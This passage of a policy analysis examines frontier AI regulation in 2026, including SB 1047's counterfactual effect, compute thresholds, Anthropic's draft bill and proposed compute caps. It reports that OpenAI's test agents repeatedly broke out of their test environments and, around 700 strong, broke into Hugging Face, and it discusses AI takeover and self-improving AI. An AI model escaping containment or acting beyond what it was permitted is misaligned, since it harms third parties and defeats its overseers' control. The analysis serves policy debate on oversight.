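The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model the work of making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

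These percentages mean that about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It also tested novices, so it can't show whether AI helps trained biologists, and the models it tested were well over a year old by December 2026. The result counts against claims made in 2025 that a chatbot could turn an amateur into a competent virologist, but it isn't strong evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe.

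Anthropic's August 2024 forecast has therefore held up better for hacking than for biology. Models acquired serious hacking ability within 20 months, and Anthropic had predicted one to three years. The forecast period for biology does not end until August 2027.

### Losses so far

Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a judge halt a model only if it was likely to soon cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident reports that leading AI companies have published describe nothing on that scale, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November note from the law firm Baker Botts.

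A forum post attributes a larger theft, at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, to AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the law firm, because AI companies' incident reports are mostly about their own models going wrong, and a theft by criminals might never appear in them. But a forum post is weak evidence for such a large claim, so there is still no confirmed billion-dollar loss from AI. Even if AI did play a part, someone would have to estimate how much the thieves could have stolen without it.

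That figure is good evidence that no catastrophe has happened yet, but it does little to rebut the case for preventing the first one. Newsom himself ruled out waiting for a catastrophe.

### Amodei's timetable

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said he still thought binding rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, and that transparency laws had been the right step in 2025. But because of Mythos Preview, he now thought governments should require outside testing and be able to block dangerous models, much as they do with aircraft. He thought harsher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he advised against adopting them before the evidence supported them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

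This timetable fits fairly well with what Anthropic wrote in 2024, when it suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense from about August 2026. Amodei asked for binding rules two months before that date. Even in its first letter, Anthropic had accepted that the state could step in before any harm if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bigger change is that in 2024 it wanted companies to design their own safety plans and answer for the results, and it now wants compulsory outside testing.

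Amodei's account of transparency is less convincing. He had expected transparency laws to supply the evidence for later rules, but the main evidence he cites did not come from them. Mythos Preview convinced him in June, and its abilities were discovered through testing, some of it by the UK institute. The evidence he added in September came mainly from the Hugging Face break-in.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. It announced this on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026) and published its full report on August 26. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed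 or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, so their review didn't cover the weeks when a warning would have been most useful.

California's transparency law, SB 53, was already in force, but it may not have required a warning either. Legislators narrowed the bill so that some kinds of incident count only if they cause harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A model that breaks out of a test in May and hurts nobody could fall outside that definition. The law may have helped in less visible ways, such as by making companies more willing to publish bad news, but that is hard to show.

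If testing and incidents produce the evidence, then compulsory testing would have been a sensible first step in 2024. SB 1047 let each developer choose its own tests. Amodei could reply that the tests of 2024 were too crude to write into a statute, but that is a good argument only against a law that specified particular tests.

The last stage of his timetable no longer held by the end of the summer. In September he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training, and he wants democratic governments to help them agree on limits to the pace. He still thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about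 controlling stronger ones.

It is reasonable to change one's mind after an event like that, but legislatures usually need much longer than three months to pass a law. Someone whose view of what is premature can change that quickly has good reason to start drafting the next rule before he is sure it's needed.

### The sceptics' case

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, argued in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He wrote that they had predicted one model would rapidly improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but that the leading models had stayed close together. He later accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favour it. His first argument is a fair criticism of one scenario, but it doesn't bear much on hacking, because rival models can be equally good and all able to break into networks, as several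 were in 2026.

The Trump administration seems more opposed to permanent rules than to government intervention. Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. But his administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its best models in June, and Amodei welcomed one of Trump's executive orders as a step towards a larger government role.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish between what a model can do and the power people give it. They think most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in the email filters and security software that protect potential victims. So they would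 rather make society more resilient and collect better evidence than restrict the models.

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. The UK institute's simulated networks had none of the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, the biology trial found no clear effect, and the break-in at Hugging Face did little damage. The argument about slow adoption has held up less well. It may be right about hospitals and banks, but a single internal test at OpenAI exposed Hugging Face to agents it had never chosen to adopt.

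### If SB 1047 had become law

Supporters of SB 1047 can reply that their bill, including its audits, would have been in force before the UK institute's test of Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face. Under California's usual rules, most of the bill would have taken effect in January 2025, and the audits would have started a year later.

But a law can be in force without being useful. The table applies the bill's main duties to the Hugging Face case, assuming OpenAI's research model was large enough for the bill to cover.

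| Duty under SB 1047 | Start | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan, secure the model and be able to shut it down | January 2025 | Yes |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2025 | Probably, if the early escapes had raised the risk of critical harm |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | January 2026 | Yes, though the first audit might not have been ready by July |
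| Don't release or use a model that poses an unreasonable risk | January 2025 | Probably not, because training and "reasonable evaluation" were exempt |

The bill probably wouldn't have banned the tests, although a lawyer could argue that running hacking tests with weak isolation was unreasonable. The duty to report had the best chance of helping. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. If the behaviour in May met that definition, the attorney general could have known about it two months before the break-in. But the 72 hours for reporting would have started only once OpenAI had good reason to believe there had been an incident, and OpenAI missed several of the signs, which an auditor might or might not have noticed.

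The veto also stopped parts of the bill that were much less controversial. In August 2024 Anthropic had said that requiring companies to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it was a major improvement "with very little downside". A year later it endorsed SB 53, praising that bill for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a year after SB 1047 would have, so California lost a year of safety disclosures that even Anthropic, which had thought much of SB 1047 premature, had wanted.

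## Compute thresholds as a legal trigger

SB 1047 would have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in only if OpenAI had used enough compute to train it. Outsiders can only guess how much it used, because leading AI companies now rarely publish that figure. Most frontier laws passed since then also start from a compute threshold, so they depend on whether anyone can count compute reliably and whether the count has much to do with danger.

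### Estimating training compute

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, as in the example of the 87-day run. The other way starts from the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. Tokens are the pieces of text it reads, each usually a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training program then works backwards to calculate how changing the parameter would have improved the prediction, which takes about four more.

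Meta published the size and the amount of training data of its Llama 3 models, so anyone can do the sum for them. One has 70 billion parameters and read about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The largest model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported that training took about 30.8 million chip-hours. At the speed used in the earlier example, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, that is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 17%, which would matter only for a model very close to a legal threshold.

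Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high and wrongly place the model over the European threshold.

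### Where the legal lines fall

| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Size or cost test | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, testing, audits |
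| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework from large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Closely follows California | Closely follows California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Closely follows California | As in California, plus outside audits |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model falls below all the general thresholds. The 405-billion-parameter model was trained with almost four times the compute of the European threshold, but only 38% of the compute of the American ones. European law therefore presumes that it carries systemic risk, while California doesn't count it as a frontier model. A developer can contest the European presumption by arguing that its model is safer than its compute would indicate, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

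American rules have added tests of company size. The Biden order based its threshold only on compute and the type of data. SB 1047 added the cost of training, and SB 53 uses the developer's revenue in the previous calendar year (statute text via Counsel Stack). Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The Illinois bill does require audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes the bill as covering only the very largest developers and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

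The Future of Privacy Forum found that the federal draft of June 2026 largely adopted these definitions from the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with the same priorities.

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with the compute used in any fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) that a developer applies to an existing model. Under a literal reading, even a ten-person company that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has a frontier model of its own. A court might reject that reading, and the company's low revenue would exempt it from the heavier duties anyway.

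### Why use such a crude measure

A compute threshold lets developers work out whether a law covers their models without testing them for danger. If the law instead applied to "dangerous" models, every developer would have to test its models to find out whether the law required it to test them. Suppose a university group trains a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of the European threshold, so the group knows that threshold doesn't apply to its model.

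At the chip speed used above, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. If chips rent for $2 an hour, that costs around $14 million, and reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs around $140 million. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, but they show that a well-funded start-up can afford to cross the European threshold, while most can't afford to cross the American one.

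This is the main reason Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* and the Institute for Law and AI's article on compute thresholds both defend compute as a first filter. A first filter can send many harmless models on to the next step without doing much damage, provided that step isn't burdensome.

Suppose 60 models are above a compute threshold and five of them need careful handling. If the law requires a short notice to the government for each model, 55 of the notices are unnecessary. If it requires a six-month review before release, it delays 55 harmless models by six months each. Defenders of compute thresholds usually have the notice in mind, while critics are often thinking of the review.

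### What the count leaves out

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, made the fullest case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. For example, she says much smaller models, including the smallest Llama 3, soon outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model. By the formula, the Llama model took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon 180B.

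DeepSeek is a more worrying example. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the compute needed to cross the European threshold. The company then built R1 on top of it, and R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time on mathematics and programming tests.

Reasoning models get much of their ability from compute used to answer questions, which the thresholds don't count. They write out a long chain of working before they answer, and each token takes about 2 operations per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens of working uses 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP on one question, about one part in 450 million of its training compute. A user can get better answers by having the model write ten times as much working, but the legal count stays the same. It also stays the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face.

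Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, causes a different problem. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter Llama model generates a trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and the training takes 4.2 × 10^23. According to the AI Act's preamble, generating synthetic data counts towards the total, but the new model still comes to about an eighth of the European threshold. Nobody adds the compute used to train the larger model, although the smaller one has learned from it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from frontier models, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

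Finally, developers can deliberately stay just under a threshold. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that prediction error falls very slowly as compute rises, so a developer that trains with 10% less compute ends up with an error only about half a percent higher. That is a small sacrifice to avoid a heavy legal burden. But this only works for companies already near the threshold. A company planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would have to shrink it tenfold to get under the American thresholds, and would fall behind its competitors.

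All this is good evidence that compute is a poor way to rank models, but weaker evidence that the thresholds have let dangerous models through. The models that caused alarm in 2026 were Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's unreleased research model, all from companies with some of the largest training budgets in the world. Their compute figures aren't public, but it is very likely that all three used more than 10^25 FLOP, and likely that they used more than 10^26. So far, the thresholds seem to have covered the models that mattered, but it is harder to say how long that will last.

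### How a fixed number ages

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 takes a ninth of that in 2026, or about 1.1 × 10^25. A 2026 model that barely crosses the European threshold would then be as capable as a 2024 model just over the American one.

Threefold a year is a mid-range estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that progress had reached about fourfold a year. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

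| Rate of improvement | Compute needed in 2026 for what took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Halving every 9 months | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| Threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Fourfold a year | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| Halving every 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

Even this range may be too narrow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argued that most of the measured gains appear only in very large training runs, and that small models have improved much more slowly than people assumed. If they are right, dangerous abilities will take longer to reach models below a threshold. But distillation and longer reasoning can improve small models in ways these estimates mostly don't count.

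As training budgets grow, a fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models, even while efficiency gains let capable models fall below it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, had counted more than 30 by June 2025, and found that developers had announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace there would be more than 60 by December 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

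A legislature that keeps the same compute threshold for years ends up with a rule that covers too many models and also misses some it should cover. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, because raising it exempts ordinary models but also more of the capable ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Lawmakers need a second test, and the right one depends on which mistake worries them more.

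### The dispute over 10^25

This problem became a public argument in October 2026, when Anthropic's draft bill leaked. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, posted that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his November 30 argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP that leading models take, and that larger companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

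The arithmetic is right, but the complaint omits the other half of the definition in Anthropic's June framework, a size test of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

The draft bill probably keeps this size test, though that isn't certain. Dropping it would be a large change to make without mentioning it, and would antagonize many start-ups for little benefit. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, CNA reports. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. But Cimino added that the draft doesn't include everything Anthropic wants, and the law firm Baker Botts describes the size test as part of the framework without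 saying whether the bill repeats it.

If so, it answers most of Sacks's complaint. Imagine a start-up that earns $40 million a year, spends $150 million a year on AI development and has just trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A couple of years later it trains another with ten times the compute, while its revenue and spending stay about the same.

| Rule | First model (2 × 10^25 FLOP) | Second model (2 × 10^26 FLOP) |
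|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Lighter duties |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Not covered | Lightest tier |
| Anthropic's June framework | Not covered | Not covered |

The start-up would have less to fear from Anthropic's framework than from the law already in force in California. Sacks's criticism fits the European rule much better, because that rule has no size test.

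Sacks would still have a point about some companies in the middle. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue might train a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP for its own customers, far behind the leaders, and the framework would cover it. It would also cover a lab with no revenue and $1 billion a year of investors' money to spend, though that lab would be a start-up only in being new. If the final bill had the compute threshold without the size test, Sacks would be right.

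Sacks compares the 10^25 threshold with the best models, and by that standard it is plainly out of date. But if the aim is to catch dangerous models, the relevant figure is the smallest amount of compute that can produce one, which falls as methods improve, even while the frontier moves up. Anthropic warns in its framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense.

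Nobody has published that smallest figure, but we can estimate how early a threshold at 10^25 FLOP would be. Suppose that in spring 2026 only a model at around 10^27 FLOP could take over a simulated company network, as Mythos Preview did. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model at 10^25 FLOP could do the same in a little over four years. The fastest rate in the table above gives just under three years, and the slowest almost eight. So for this danger, a threshold at 10^25 FLOP is probably several years early.

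Under the same supposition, models with that ability would start to fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American laws between the autumn of 2027 and early 2030. Passing a law often takes two years or more, so legislators who want to keep a purely compute-based rule effective would need to start revising it soon, and perhaps now. If the ability needs less than 10^27 FLOP today, they have less time.

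A compute threshold set a few years too early does little harm if it triggers duties that cost companies little or if a size test protects small companies. It does more harm if nobody can change it later. Under the June framework, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks rulemaking power is "almost nonexistent" in the leaked draft. Hashim (2026) similarly complains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that, with state laws displaced, stronger rules could come only from Congress. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is also hard to adjust, because a new definition would need a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update.

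### Regulating the company instead

If a law already relies heavily on company size, it may not need to count compute at all. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the model is a poor target for regulation and propose regulating the large companies that build the most powerful systems. They point out that American law already takes this approach in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly. They don't want it to be the only kind of AI rule, and they leave aside narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

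The Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for regulating companies rather than individual models. Under a model-based law, regulators would have to establish how much compute went into the unreleased model mainly responsible, and whether an internal test counts as using it. If the law applied to the company instead, they could examine whether OpenAI ran its tests safely, regardless of which model got out.

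A trigger based on company size also handles growth in training budgets better than a compute threshold does, because a hundred more models can cross 10^25 FLOP without any small company becoming large enough to be covered.

A law about large developers has to define which developers are large. One test in a draft statute by Ball is an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over a year. This is a reasonable measure of how many people a faulty product could affect, but a bad measure of how dangerous a lab is, because a company with no customers can have a model that breaks into networks.

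Revenue has a similar weakness as a trigger. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, says the bill's earlier draft used only revenue, so a lab with plenty of capital and no sales could have trained frontier models without any obligations under the bill. The filed bill puts every developer above the 10^26 compute threshold in the lowest tier, which has to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The next tier is for large developers, which need both revenue and heavy spending to qualify. The top tier requires $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The post estimates that only about five companies would reach the top tier.

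Because those tiers join their criteria with "and", a lab that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an annual audit. Anthropic's framework uses "or", so the same lab would face its full set of duties. For a law about catastrophic risk, "or" is the better choice, because a lack of revenue doesn't make a model safer.

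SB 53's revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. It uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue surges in January doesn't become a large developer until the following January. Anthropic's chief executive said that its revenue grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in early 2026, which suggests how much revenue can grow within a year, although Anthropic was already far above the threshold.

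More seriously, size tests also become outdated, because the money needed to build a dangerous model falls along with the compute as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, a training run that cost $140 million in 2024 would cost about $16 million in 2026, even if chips got no cheaper. A rule for companies that spend a billion dollars would not cover that model's developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore solves the problem Sacks complains about but leaves the one Hooker raises mostly unsolved.

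This gap is tolerable for now because the most capable models come from large companies, and rules for those companies can also make their models harder to steal or distil. It would become serious if small developers could cheaply reproduce what Mythos Preview did. A capability threshold would close the gap in principle, but someone would have to test the small developers' models to know which had crossed it. A company with twenty employees might have to pay for a biological weapons evaluation to find out whether the law applied.

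## Caps on compute

The compute thresholds in European and Californian law attach duties to large training runs, but a compute cap would set a limit that most developers could not exceed. Campaigners and researchers have proposed three designs. A run cap limits the compute that goes into any one model. A capacity cap limits how much computing power anyone can bring together. A share cap lets a company own as many chips as it likes, but limits the fraction it can use to make its models more capable.

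### Limits on training runs and chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the European threshold, and Meta used about six times as much for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Smaller runs, down to 10^22 FLOP, could go ahead under monitoring. The treaty also limits chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing others.)

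The limit on chips makes the run cap much easier to enforce. Someone who hid 16 H100s in a basement, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Finishing in three months would take more than 300 of them, and it would be hard to buy that much expensive hardware without attracting attention.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, would set the run cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. He would also limit a finished model to 10^20 operations a second, roughly the useful output of 250,000 H100s. The chips would help to enforce this, because they would stop working without regular permission. Below the caps, he would make developers liable for any harm done by their most general and autonomous systems, even if they had not been careless, though models at or below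 a tenth of the caps could be exempt from this stricter rule.

Aguirre's cap would allow the developer's 87-day run, although at 3 × 10^26 FLOP the model would be too large for the exemption. The same run would use 300 times the compute the treaty allows.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by ControlAI, combines compute caps with licences. An international body would set the caps and could lower them as methods improve, and only a multinational laboratory could exceed the highest cap. The plan aims to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, for 20 years.

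The other two plans have no such date. Aguirre and the institute would keep their limits until people know how to control systems that exceed them, which the institute thinks could take decades. That condition is hard to write into law because researchers don't agree on what would prove that such a system was under control. Without an agreed test, a cap could outlast the danger by years, or end as soon as an important government lost patience.

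### How a fixed cap erodes

Gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken run caps as they do compute thresholds, but the consequences are worse for caps because a cap is supposed to limit ability by itself. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, then after two years a cap of 10^27 FLOP permits abilities that would have required 9 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. To keep the original limit on ability, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP by then.

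The treaty's much lower cap weakens at the same rate. It would ban a model like the 70-billion-parameter Llama on the first day, but allow an equally capable one less than two years later.

This calculation probably overstates the erosion under a strict cap, since researchers need large experiments to find better methods, and many of the gains seem to appear only in large training runs. The institute would also restrict the research itself. That closes the gap in principle, but it means policing what scientists study as well as how many chips they use. Lowering the cap every year is less intrusive, but it would outlaw training runs that were legal a year earlier, and a legislature might not be willing to do that more than once or twice.

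### Limiting the share spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published in November, presents a plan from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. The plan avoids choosing a number of FLOP. It starts with an accounting system and introduces the cap later.

First, each company logs every job that runs on its chips. The log records who started the job, what type of chip it used and for how long, and details such as the model and the data. The company then converts its use of different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer.

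Next, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It includes an estimate of its own error and describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it claims were unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor checks all this. The group calls the result a verified compute allocation disclosure.

The company cuts the share that goes to capability research only after that. Larsen and Dean give a hypothetical example of a company before and after.

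| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The missing one or two per cent is customer traffic that the company later trains on. Larsen and Dean count that as capability work too, so the total for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%.

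They admit that they have no precise definition of capability research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, had tried to avoid this problem by suggesting that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and publish the safety research, including the code. If a company used its safety budget to improve its models, its competitors could then use the discoveries for free. But researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's real systems, for fear of publishing its secrets.

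A cap on the share of compute a company can use for capabilities work slows that work but still lets it grow. Imagine a company with a million chips, of which 660,000 work on capabilities. A 15% cap cuts that to 150,000. But if the company doubles its chips every year, it will have 600,000 working on capabilities two years later, almost as many as before the cap. Without the cap, it would have had 2.6 million.

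### A year's delay

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems build better AI systems, faster and faster, with little human help. The estimate assumes that such an explosion is coming and that the cap takes effect within about six weeks of the plan's publication. No legislature works that fast, so companies would have had to adopt the cap voluntarily.

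The August paper shows how much forecasts like this depend on judgement. It modelled a stricter limit, which left 5% of compute for capability research and began once AI could fully automate software engineering. The group assumed that safety research would also produce ideas useful for capabilities, worth another 5% of compute. Nobody has measured this effect, and changing the assumption from 5% to 15% would double the effective research budget. The group ran its forecasting model twice, once with each of two members' median guesses for the other inputs.

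Larsen and Dean call their estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any particular detail. They also think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as the institute's treaty or an international agreement that the group designed.

The August paper explains that another weakness of a fixed share is that most of the extra time comes early, while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger models could help with safety research.

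The plan also depends on companies reporting their compute use honestly. The fuller online version, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), accepts that the basic audit would not be reliable enough once companies had a strong reason to cheat. Dean and Larsen think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, which would weaken the cap but not make it useless.

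The disclosures could be worth having without any cap. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every way of slowing AI needs them, because a company could otherwise break the rules by using chips that nobody was monitoring. Even a rule that required official approval for training runs would depend on knowing that no run was happening elsewhere. A disclosure rule also doesn't restrict a company's research, so justifying it requires much less evidence of danger. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies start by adding the figures to the safety frameworks they already publish under California's SB 53.

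### The case for capping now

A cap would be easier to run now than it might be later. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars needed to develop a cutting-edge model. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that these companies also depend on chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. If efficiency keeps improving, more companies will be able to build dangerous models with fewer chips, and inspectors will have more sites to check.

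The more urgent argument is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In November 2026 METR reported on a long investigation inside Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away.

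The range around METR's estimate is 1.3 to 3 times, so the acceleration might be modest, and METR measured only one company. But the finding matters for timing. If the pace of research doubles again, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive after eight years' worth of progress at the old rate, instead of four. A government that waits until everyone agrees that AI can do the research might find that AI has already passed even more dangerous milestones.

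In August, members of the AI Futures Project expected full automation of software engineering between 2027 and 2030, but they were divided on an aggressive slowdown. Some thought it would clearly be good right away, and others thought it would do little or no good yet. They agreed on trying a moderate slowdown so that officials and auditors could learn how to run it. By November, Lifland was writing that companies should start as soon as possible.

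### What a cap would give up

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that a slowdown could delay cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. People harmed by the delay will never know which treatment they missed, so the harm is easy to overlook.

The loss depends a lot on the cap's design. Under the treaty's run cap, nobody could train a new model as large as some from 2024. Under the share cap, companies would have more chips to serve their existing customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, so a hospital could use today's models more cheaply but would wait longer for better ones.

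Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would therefore prepare for a slowdown now but begin it only if automated research crossed a defined danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. This is close to a share cap with a delayed start. Even then, they are not sure the benefits would outweigh the harm, partly because a government might run the scheme badly.

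### Stockpiled compute

A cap can also cause problems when it ends, because computing power left unused under the cap can quickly be put to work. The AI Futures Project calls this unused power "dry tinder". Second Thoughts describes a similar buildup that happened without a cap before ChatGPT. Factories were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and companies could turn that capacity over to AI once there was demand. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

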